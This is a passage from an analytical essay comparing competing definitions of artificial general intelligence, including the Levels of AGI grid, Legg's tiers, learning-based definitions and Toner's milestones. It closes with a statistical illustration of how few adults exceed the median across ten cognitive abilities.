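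In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) gives another reason for treating people and machines differently. He argues that only the human mind is a black box, because scientists do not fully understand how it produces behavior and have no explanation that leaves intelligence out. They do have such an explanation for a language model, because they know that it works by predicting the next token from statistical patterns. Vannacci doesn't rule out AGI, but he would want to see behavior that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

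One problem with Vannacci's standard is that engineers know what they trained the model to do, but not in detail how it does it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Even a complete account of how brain cells produce speech would not show that people had never been intelligent, so it isn't clear why a complete account of a model should count against the model's intelligence.

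Some critics think intelligence requires a particular kind of mechanism. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) deny that a vast assembly of separate calculators would be progress toward intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) responds that their criteria would rule out almost all intelligent human action. If human expertise is mostly narrow and brittle, then a machine made of millions of specialized modules should count as generally intelligent too. This argument depends heavily on its premise about human expertise, but it is reasonable to judge humans and machines by the same standard.

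The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three complaints about the definition. It is circular, because "cognitive tasks" presumably means tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. And it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, without defining intelligence itself. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

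The definition could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks it covers. The comparison with pyrite is a more serious objection, because nothing in the definition separates intelligence from a good imitation. Feser also argues that computers can only imitate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares this to a stage magician who improves his sleight of hand, which makes the illusion better but brings him no closer to real magic. Readers of his blog asked whether this meant there was any task a computer could never do. If there is none, his argument can't help anyone decide how capable AGI has to be, because a machine that ran a hospital would be as much an imitation as one that filled in a form.

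The coworker definition largely avoids this dispute. A company that uses AI to audit its accounts wants the accounts to be correct, and it doesn't have to decide whether the AI understands them. Supporters of the human-level definition say that a machine has intelligence, so they have to explain what intelligence is.

### Goals, bodies, mistakes and slow learning

Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions and did not need to start conversations to count as intelligent. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility but not for intelligence.

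Will Conner, on Daily Nous, found this much too hasty. He wrote that it is at least plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. A contributor to Leiter Reports argued in support of this idea that nobody has specified the task in a truly new situation, so something has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does that, then the general part of the intelligence belongs to the user, and the model is only a very versatile tool.

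Another contributor replied that this is mostly a product decision. Companies want predictable models, so they avoid building ones that develop their own aims, although researchers have experimented with agents that do. Reasoning models also set themselves smaller goals on the way to an answer and return to them when one approach fails. Ordinary life often requires setting smaller goals like these. Someone who helps a neighbor with an insurance form did not choose the overall goal, but has to notice that a receipt is missing and decide where to look for it. An AI that could not do this would fail the human-level definition, but it is less clear that it would also need aims of its own.

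The authors consider it anthropocentric bias to require only AI to have a body. They note that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech without being any less intelligent, and argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio.

On Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed that the definition had shifted between these two parts of the article. At the start, general intelligence meant being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a *human* can do. Controlling a body is one of the things human minds do, so the radio alien might be very intelligent and still not meet that definition. Conner added that Hawking is a poor example of a mind that has no body and doesn't make its own decisions, because he had a body and made his own decisions.

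Story's criticism seems correct, but the authors could repair the argument by saying that "almost all" leaves room for a system without motor skills, or by limiting the definition to tasks that people do with language and images. They would then have to admit that they had chosen the tasks, and that a different choice would give a different answer.

When critics point out that models make things up, Chen and colleagues reply that this is happening less often and that people also have false memories and state them with confidence. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that models and people make different kinds of mistakes, because a model picks the wrong statistical match and can go wrong in ways no person would. Another reader observed that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky. David Duffy defended Chen and colleagues by comparing models to people with Korsakoff's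 syndrome, a neurological condition that causes severe gaps in memory. He does not think these gaps mean the patients lack general intelligence.

Some experimental evidence supports the professor's view. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in *Nature*, describes a study that asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings, even when the material they were reading described the matter as uncertain. This is a better objection than a list of errors, because knowing when to hesitate is an ordinary human ability. The finding applies only to the models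 in that study, though, and does not show that a language model could never learn to hesitate.

The last of these disputes is about learning. A child learns a new concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess player who took ten years to become a master is as good as one who took a year.

That is true of chess, but if both players started learning an unfamiliar game on Monday, the fast learner would probably be ahead by Friday. General intelligence ought to include this ability to learn new games. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data, so a high score does not imply an ability to reason generally. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the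 difference in learning, which is that human brains may form compact abstractions while language models mostly store a huge number of special cases. If so, a model could match ordinary people on familiar tasks and fall behind on unfamiliar ones.

### Test scores and the wider world

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the *Nature* article of redefining AGI to make it easier to reach. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and not just success on a fixed set of tests. This is a fair description of what Goertzel and others wrote. But their definitions didn't say how well a system had to perform, so they support requiring flexibility but not requiring better performance than an ordinary person's.

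They also distrust the tests. Eugene Goostman, an early chatbot, reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by taking advantage of gullible judges. In medical studies, some models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information from the question, which suggests they hadn't been relying on it, and became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare such results to a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

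In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) thinks it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of intelligence and then test it for those same signs. He makes an exception for computer code, which either runs or does not. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that models' gains on the tests are real but argues that the tests don't cover everything general intelligence requires. A supporter of the human-level definition can agree with all of this and ask for better tests, ideally made up of ordinary activities that nobody has prepared the model for.

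Two other parts of the reply are less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that AI has had little economic effect, citing an estimate that automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This is relevant to whether AI can do expert work, but it is little evidence about ordinary intelligence, because a typical untrained adult would not raise the productivity of a law firm or a laboratory either. They also dismissed AI's early solutions to open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, sometimes on problems that were still open because few people cared about them. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so that part of the argument is out of date.

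### The lowest bar

More than two years before the *Nature* article, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that AGI existed, even though the models of the time invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, and later computers were much better at being general-purpose, but it was the first general-purpose computer because its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions.

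In their view, language models had become general in the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the languages they knew, and the kinds of input they could handle, such as images and sound. The models could also learn a task from instructions in a prompt. For example, a user could explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, and a capable model might offer "love" and "hate" although it had never trained on the task. This is the best available answer to the complaint about slow learning, because training a model takes an enormous amount of data, but the finished model needs few examples to learn a new task.

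Agüera y Arcas and Norvig draw the important line between systems that do only what their engineers had in mind and systems that do things their engineers never thought of. They say that current models perform "competently", but the distinction doesn't depend on human performance, so a system could be worse than a schoolchild at long division and still count as general. This makes theirs the lowest bar among the views that treat current AI as AGI. Their definition is based on generality alone, and it belongs with the human-level definition mainly because neither requires expertise.

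They wrote that fixing every flaw in the models would mean building a superintelligence. That claim is too convenient, because fixing some flaws would only bring a model up to an ordinary human standard. Lawyers expect any paralegal not to invent court cases, for example. They were more careful about exams, and accepted, as Davis and Ng do, that passing one shows less about a model than about a person.

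Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explained the reluctance to recognize AGI by doubts about the tests, loyalty to other theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the first, which they called healthy, is a reason to think they might be wrong. The others are guesses about motives. More usefully, they distinguished two kinds of criticism. Some critics predict that a certain design will never pass a test, and are proved wrong if it does. Others, including Maudlin and Vannacci, insist that a system must both pass the test and have the right design. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that if passing a test is not enough, someone should improve the test.

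### Baby, weak and strong AGI

A single bar this low puts very different systems under one name. One supporter of a modest definition, writing online in 2025, proposed three grades:

| Grade | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as an average person, but possibly without long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning |
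| Strong AGI | Do everything that an average person can do on a computer |

In this scheme, AI as good as the best humans is weak superintelligence, and AI far beyond them is strong superintelligence. What many people call AGI therefore counts as superintelligence. The proposal's author thought that baby AGI had arrived with GPT-4 or, a little later, with the first reasoning models, and that weak AGI had almost arrived.

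One argument for these grades is that "general intelligence" ought to describe what ordinary people have. Another is that smaller milestones would help the public notice progress. If the first named milestone is AI that rivals geniuses, people can keep saying "it isn't AGI yet" through years of rapid progress, and the next thing they hear may be that a superintelligence exists. Two grades reached within a few years of each other would show the pace better than one distant goal.

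Todd fears the opposite, that people who hear AGI has arrived but see no change in their lives will stop taking it seriously. Another objection is that people who have read about the dangers of AGI for years will assume the word refers to the AI they were warned about. The author replied that most of those warnings, including Bostrom's, were about superintelligence. Neither side has offered evidence about how the public reacts. Todd's worry seems to apply more to a bare announcement that AGI is here than to the name "baby AGI", which leads people to expect something bigger.

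The strong grade has a problem with skills that most people never learn. Most people do not know the rules of chess, but it would be strange to call a system strong AGI if it could not learn to play a passable game. One suggested fix is to compare the system with a median person who has had a month of training at each task, which is close to Altman's trainable coworker. But the standard then depends heavily on the length of the training. The median person can play chess badly after a month and might be a competent accountant after ten years, so a definition that says only "appropriate training" could end up requiring professional skill.

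### Three meanings of "human-level"

*Turing cycles*, a short critique of the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense but not in another. People use the term in at least three senses.

"Human-level" can mean that a system reasons about as well as an average person. This is the weak version of the standard and the one most favorable to current AI, since a system can meet it without retaining anything from one day to the next. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain that it is hard to apply because a system may be much better than people at absorbing text and much worse at something else, and there is no principled way to weigh the two. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests are useful because people's scores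 correlate with their other abilities, which may not be true of machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why humans should be the standard at all, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they lack some human skills.

It can also mean that a system does *everything* an average person can do, either on a computer or in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel attribute a version of this to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behavior on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Under this reading, excelling at mathematics cannot make up for being unable to remember last week's conversation. The standard is much more demanding than the previous one, but an ordinary person still meets it.

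On the third reading, a human-level system can do everything that at least one person can do. The phrase "all the tasks that a human can do" is ambiguous between this and what a typical human can do. On the third reading, the system has to match a mathematician at proofs, a translator at Finnish poetry and a grandmaster at chess. The standard for each task is the person who does it best.

At that point, the definition no longer describes an ordinary person. It sets an expert standard higher than Aschenbrenner's, because it requires matching the best person in every field at once. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* explicitly sets a threshold of this kind and says that no individual human reaches it, only large groups of top experts combined. Others adopt such a standard unintentionally when they call AGI a human-level milestone but argue that it must be far away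 because no model has done what Einstein did.

Chen and colleagues start from wording that allows this third reading, but they reject it by saying that no individual can do everything. A contributor to Leiter Reports thought this was too lenient on the machines. No physicist has also mastered number theory, but physicists lack a language model's memory, energy supply and library, and a person with all of those ought to do much better than an average one. That is a reasonable expectation of a machine with such advantages, but it demands more than human-level intelligence, because an ordinary person could meet it only with resources that no person has.

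## Proposals that avoid a single threshold

Under both definitions a system either is AGI or isn't, so people have to agree on a threshold before they can use the term. Several researchers have tried to avoid setting a threshold. Most of them propose a scale instead, and a few would drop the term.

### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023). Legg, who had suggested the term AGI two decades earlier, was a co-author. The team guessed that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. They based their scale on the levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss a partly self-driving car without first agreeing on whether it "really" drives itself.

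"Levels of AGI" compares nine existing definitions and proposes rules for rating AI systems. A rating should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, so the system need not be conscious or think like a person. The rating also shouldn't depend on whether the system is actually put to use. A system that could do a lawyer's job would get credit for it even if the law kept it out of court.

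The grid's two axes are generality and performance. Generality is the breadth of a system's abilities, which is either narrow or general. Performance has six levels, and a system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most tasks of the relevant kind, though it may do far better on some. The examples are from Morris and colleagues.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
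|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
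| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

At the first level, Emerging, a system only has to match someone without the skill, but from Competent upward it is compared with adults who have the skill. At these higher levels, a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

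A general system also has to learn new skills and recognize when to ask a person for help. Both abilities help distinguish a coworker from a system that only does well on exams. Morris and colleagues thought physical skills would make a system more general, but did not require them.

"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from ability, running from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. A consultant does substantial work only when someone calls on it, a collaborator is an equal partner, and an expert leads the work while people advise it. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. Even when cars can drive themselves, a driving instructor may want one that doesn't, because the student has to learn. Similarly, a company could use an AGI rated Expert in ability only to summarize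 documents. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI.

In the first version, from November 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as Emerging AGI. The chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues last revised the paper in September 2025. By then they had renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but had not changed the ratings or added any for newer models. The words "not yet achieved" in the current version therefore describe the AI of 2023. Mathematics, then a weak subject for chatbots, is now one of AI's strongest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

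### Where the two definitions fall on the grid

Morris and colleagues placed several earlier definitions on their scale. The claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that language models were already AGI fits the Emerging level. Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, falls under Competent. They put the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional, which seems too high. An AI that did better work than 60 percent of accountants would outperform most accountants, which is arguably all the charter requires, but it would rate no higher than Competent.

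The grid compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. At chemical research, those people are mostly chemists with PhDs, so an AI as good as a typical PhD chemist would be at about the 50th percentile, which is Competent, although the wording of Aschenbrenner's later definition suggests Expert. An AI as good as the specialist that Todd thinks an employer would look for would also be Competent.

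The human-level definition can end up in the same row. Nearly every adult can follow the plot of a film, so nearly all adults count as skilled at it, and an AI that did it as well as an ordinary person would be Competent. But an ordinary person is unskilled at checking a merger contract, so an AI that did no better at that task would be Emerging at most.

The two definitions can require the same level and still differ, because they are based on different tasks. A Competent AGI has the abilities of an ordinary person if the tasks mostly involve films, card games and insurance forms, but it could staff a law firm if they mostly involve contracts, audits and experiments. Morris and colleagues removed much of the ambiguity about percentiles, but they didn't settle which tasks to include.

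"Levels of AGI" leaves open which tasks count, how many of them a system must manage, and whether some, such as learning, should be compulsory. It says that a Competent AGI performs at the Competent level on "most" cognitive tasks, but a footnote gives the expected eventual requirement as a very high percentage, though probably below 100. A system that manages 60 percent of the tasks would qualify under the first wording but not the second.

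*AGI Defined*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that the paper by Morris and colleagues contains neither a list of tasks nor a method for choosing one. Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which researchers would keep adding tasks, with good reason, since any fixed list goes out of date. *AGI Defined* jokes that if someone had written OpenAI's definition in the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70 percent of the world's work, the internal combustion engine would have met it. But someone has to control changes to the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the grid highly for treating generality and autonomy explicitly but lower on this point, because no fixed procedure governs how the levels or tests would change.

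Another complaint is that the generality axis has only two values. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer five grades of breadth instead, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the two scales side by side. An agent in the fourth grade can work in most human cognitive domains. The five grades better describe a system that is good at office work but very bad at dealing with people, which the original grid would have to call either narrow or general. Someone still has to decide what the domains are and where the boundaries between them lie.

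Other scales include both sides' thresholds under separate names. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), AI at the average human level is "weak" AGI, AI at expert level on most tasks with limited autonomy is "partial" AGI, and only an autonomous system at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks is "full" AGI. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves "Full AGI" for systems that match human professionals in every family of tasks, at a cost that competes with expert teams. One level below is "Baby AGI", which has to sustain projects for at least 30 days. The scheme with baby, weak and strong grades used the same name for a system that only solves new problems at a below-average human level. A scale lets people describe a system's progress, but they can still disagree about which level should be called AGI.

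### Legg's tiers and his test

Legg now uses a simpler scale with three tiers. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the scale, based on his interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony, and superintelligence goes beyond that.

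Minimal AGI is a version of the human-level definition, but no tier corresponds to the expert-level coworker. An AI that worked as a competent lawyer, chemist and accountant would be well past minimal AGI, but it would not be full AGI if it could never produce an original theory. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so much of what employers care about would happen between the two.

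His test for minimal AGI has two stages. First, the system has to pass a broad suite of tasks that people can typically do. Then teams of people with access to every detail of the system spend months looking for an ordinary cognitive task that it fails. The system passes the test if they find none.

The second stage is a good answer to the worry that companies train their models for the test, because no developer can prepare a system for every question that a determined opponent might think up over several months. In an earlier interview, published by The Cognitive Revolution as *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, Legg said that a specific ability is much easier to measure than generality. The second stage also deals with this difficulty, since the searchers only have to find an exception rather than measure generality.

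A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, and its strength depends on how skilled and persistent the searchers were. The searchers also need a rule for what counts as a weakness. People misjudge probabilities and forget names, so a system shouldn't fail for doing the same. The obvious rule is that a weakness is something most people can do and the system can't. With that rule, Legg's test precisely checks the strict form of the human-level definition, where excellence at mathematics can't make up for failing at something easy, but it doesn't explain why that definition is the right one.

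*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what such a suite might contain. This paper also came from Google DeepMind, and Legg and Morris were among its co-authors. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the AI and a large sample of people the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and calculate the percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty.

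The result is a profile instead of a single score. A system might beat 95 percent of people at reasoning but only 20 percent at learning, and Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with some things most people can do. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They do not say which of these profiles would be AGI.

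Burnell and colleagues' sample consists of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school diploma, chosen to represent the population. *Levels of AGI* compared systems with people who had the relevant skill, so the same percentile now means something very different. If fewer than one adult in a hundred is a chemist, a system could reach the 99th percentile on a chemistry test without matching any chemist. Within three years the laboratory had moved from a reference group that suits the coworker definition to one that suits the human-level definition. Burnell and colleagues also say that tests of mental faculties are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will do. Supporters of the coworker definition have been saying roughly the same about exams.

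When the paper was written, there were almost no good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. These include the abilities that matter most for distinguishing a colleague from a chatbot with broad knowledge.

### AGI as the ability to learn

Some researchers think general intelligence is what people use when they don't already know what to do, and that it shouldn't be defined by a list of abilities, however long. The best-known of them is Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI on unfamiliar problems. In 2019 he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the learner knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

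If two programs play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after a million practice hands and the other after ten, a test of playing strength would give them the same score. By Chollet's measure, the second is more intelligent, unless its programmers built in knowledge of similar games.

These definitions vary in how much they require. Morris and colleagues quote Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, who described AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". His description specifies breadth but not how fast the system must learn or how good it must become. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to human intelligence. Chollet would also measure progress against humans. None of them requires expert knowledge, so a typical adult's ignorance of law wouldn't count against that person.

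Learning-based definitions therefore fit well with the human-level definition, but they also fit Altman's trainable coworker. If an AI could learn any job, it would need only training to go from meeting the human-level definition to meeting the expert-level one.

Learning-based definitions have the same problem that Miessler found in Altman's median coworker, which is that people differ in what they can learn. An AI that learned as well as the median person might quickly pick up card games and office routines but never master contract law. Supporters of such a definition therefore have to specify what the system must be able to learn and how quickly, and both require choosing ordinary people or experts as the standard.

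Learning speed is easier to measure in one kind of task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions. ARC Prize did not claim that this made the model AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says that the games test only one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

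### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the emphasis on learning. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun is one of its four authors. Its proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. The proposed measure is how quickly the AI learns.

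They reject the word "general" even for people. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, they think evolution fitted human minds to some problems and not others. They add that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. A modern computer can easily run a program that beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

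Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a human brain with enough time, memory and data could in principle learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. This is true, but hardly anyone who calls people generally intelligent means that they can solve all possible problems.

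Their second argument is about efficiency. The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning says that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method does well on some problems by making assumptions that don't suit others. They conclude that specialists will beat generalists, so the best AI for predicting how proteins fold should not also do the laundry. They allow an exception for a large system that sends each task to a specialized part of itself. Such a system would be a single product that does both jobs, and an employer wouldn't care how it was organized inside.

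The new goal also has some of the problems they find in the old ones. They call OpenAI's charter impossible to assess because evaluators would have to test a system on an ever-growing list of tasks. The list of "any task humans can do" is at least as long, and knowing how fast a system learned twenty of those tasks does not show how it would do on the next one. They also leave "useful" undefined, saying others can debate whether it should mean economic value or whatever society agrees on.

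The goal is also higher than either definition of AGI requires. An AI that could learn every profession, but only to the level of a solid practitioner, would fall short of it. The goal may be a good one for research, but it can't be used to determine whether such an AI has general intelligence.

### Whether "human-level" refers to anything

Goldfeder and colleagues think humans are too narrow to be the standard. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that humans don't provide a standard at all, because they differ in ability, culture, education and the tools they have. Nobody has settled which tasks to compare, how to combine the scores, or how much time and computing power to allow. The claim that a system performs "at the level of a human" therefore has no fixed reference point, and Majumdar calls it a sociological comparison.

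Under the proposed replacement, a system is AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. Majumdar proves that the same system can qualify under one distribution but not another.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 at reviewing contracts and 0.5 at calming angry customers, and needs an average of 0.8 to qualify. If contracts make up a share *p* of its tasks, its average is 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which reaches 0.8 only if *p* is at least 0.75. The same system would therefore qualify in most law offices and fail in any call center.

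The proof uses a more extreme case, in which one distribution contains only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. The proof is valid, but nobody who defines AGI has such a list in mind, so it doesn't show that *reasonable* lists would disagree. Majumdar also writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If a system may fail 5 percent of the time, the change has to move more than 5 percent of the weight onto tasks it can't do.

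Majumdar is right that "human-level" is incomplete until someone says which humans, which tasks and under what conditions. But that is a reason to finish the definition, and Burnell and colleagues have specified several of the missing details. "Average height" is also meaningless until someone names a population, but that doesn't make height a sociological matter. "Expert-level" is incomplete in the same way, because experts also vary and a chemist is usually not an expert in law, so Majumdar's argument favors neither definition.

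### Naming milestones instead

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that people should stop using the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did no harm in the early 2000s, when an AI program might read zip codes or filter spam and everyone understood the direction that "general" implied. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Because their abilities are so uneven, Toner expects long gaps between the dates when different definitions are met. Depending on the speaker, AGI may now mean anything from OpenAI's o3 model with tools to an AI that could run civilization without any people.

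Toner thinks people mostly need the word for two purposes. Sometimes they want to say that AI still has a lot of room to improve, and then they can simply say so, or talk about superintelligence, which is also fuzzy but still far enough away. At other times they want to predict that the world will change once AI reaches a certain point. She would have them name the point and explain why it matters, and suggests four:

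- AI research and development is fully automated, which could make AI improve very rapidly.
- AI is as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- AI is self-sufficient and no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else.
- AI is conscious, or deserves moral consideration for some other reason.

These milestones differ a lot in how well they avoid the dispute. Self-sufficiency avoids it completely, because it involves no comparison with humans, expert or ordinary. Automated research is the job Aschenbrenner treats as decisive, but reaching this milestone doesn't require the system to be general. A rough way to check for it is Todd's question of whether a laboratory would miss its AI more than its staff. "As adaptable as humans" still leaves open which humans to compare against. The last milestone, consciousness, is separate from the dispute, but scientists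 have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine.

Toner also cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's complaint that people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently. For people who expect AI to transform the world, she recommends referring to vivid events instead, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Anyone with the statistics could check that, but it would do little to help an office worker who wants to know when an AI can do her job, because that would probably happen much earlier.

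Milestones work well for forecasters and governments, who usually care about a particular consequence they can name. They are less useful to someone who wants to know whether a machine has the kind of intelligence ordinary people have. Even without using the term "AGI", that person still has to decide what ordinary people can do.

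## Which people would meet each definition, and whether that matters

A definition that requires ordinary ability in many areas at once can be much harder to meet than it sounds, because almost nobody is at least average at everything. Someone who reads quickly, for example, may have no sense of direction.

### Above the median in ten abilities

Suppose a definition requires a system to do better than the median adult at each of ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both use ten abilities. People can take the same test, and the share who would pass is easy to estimate.

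Half of all adults are above the median in any one ability. If the ten abilities were unrelated, the share of adults above the median in all ten would be (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1 percent).

In reality, people who do well in one mental ability tend to do well in others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores on a set of cognitive tests. If every pair of the ten abilities has a correlation of 0.5, that factor accounts for 55 percent, which is within this range. If the scores are also jointly normal (a bell curve in ten dimensions), 1/11 of adults, or about 9 percent, are above the median in all ten.

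To prove this, we can treat each score, measured from the median, as the sum of two parts. One part, *G*, is the same for all ten of a person's abilities, and the other, *E*<sub>1</sub> to *E*<sub>10</sub>, is separate for each ability. All eleven numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve, centered on zero. Half of the variation in each score then comes from *G*, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

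A person is above the median in the first ability if *G* + *E*<sub>1</sub> is more than zero, or equivalently if *E*<sub>1</sub> is greater than −*G*. The person is above the median in all ten if −*G* is smaller than every *E*. Because the bell curve is symmetric around zero, −*G* and the ten *E*s are eleven independent draws from the same curve. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that −*G* is the smallest is 1 in 11.

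By the same reasoning, −*G* is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order. So the number of abilities in which a person is above the median is equally likely to be any number from zero to ten. The share of people above the median in at least six is 5/11, or 45 percent. The table adds two other requirements.

| What a person has to do | Share of adults if abilities are unrelated | Share if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
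|---|---|---|
| Beat the lowest tenth of adults in all ten abilities | 35% | 60% |
| Beat the median in at least six | 38% | 45% |
| Beat the median in all ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| Reach the top tenth in all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 0.16%, or about 1 in 600 |

The word "all" matters more than the word "median". Changing "all ten" to "most" raises the share of adults who qualify from 9 percent to 45 percent. Even if the standard were low enough for nine in ten adults to pass each test, 40 percent would still fail at least one of the ten.

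This is only an illustration, because real abilities don't all correlate equally and nobody has shown that ten is the right number. With twenty abilities, the share of people above the median in all of them would fall to 1/21, or under 5 percent, even though nobody would have become less able. But the general result doesn't depend on the exact correlation. The share above the median in all ten abilities is about 4 percent at the low end of the 40 to 60 percent range and about 11 percent at the high end.

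A definition that compares people with specialists excludes nearly everyone. Suppose each of ten fields employs the 1 percent of adults who are best at it. The median specialist in a field is then better at it than 99.5 percent of adults. In the correlated version of the model, only about two adults in a million would match the median specialist in all ten fields.

Even that is generous, because professional skill takes time to acquire. A bright person may be good at both reasoning and memory without extra effort, but hours spent learning surgery can't be spent learning tax law. If each profession took five years to learn, learning all ten would take 50 years.

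### PhDs, graduates and half of all jobs

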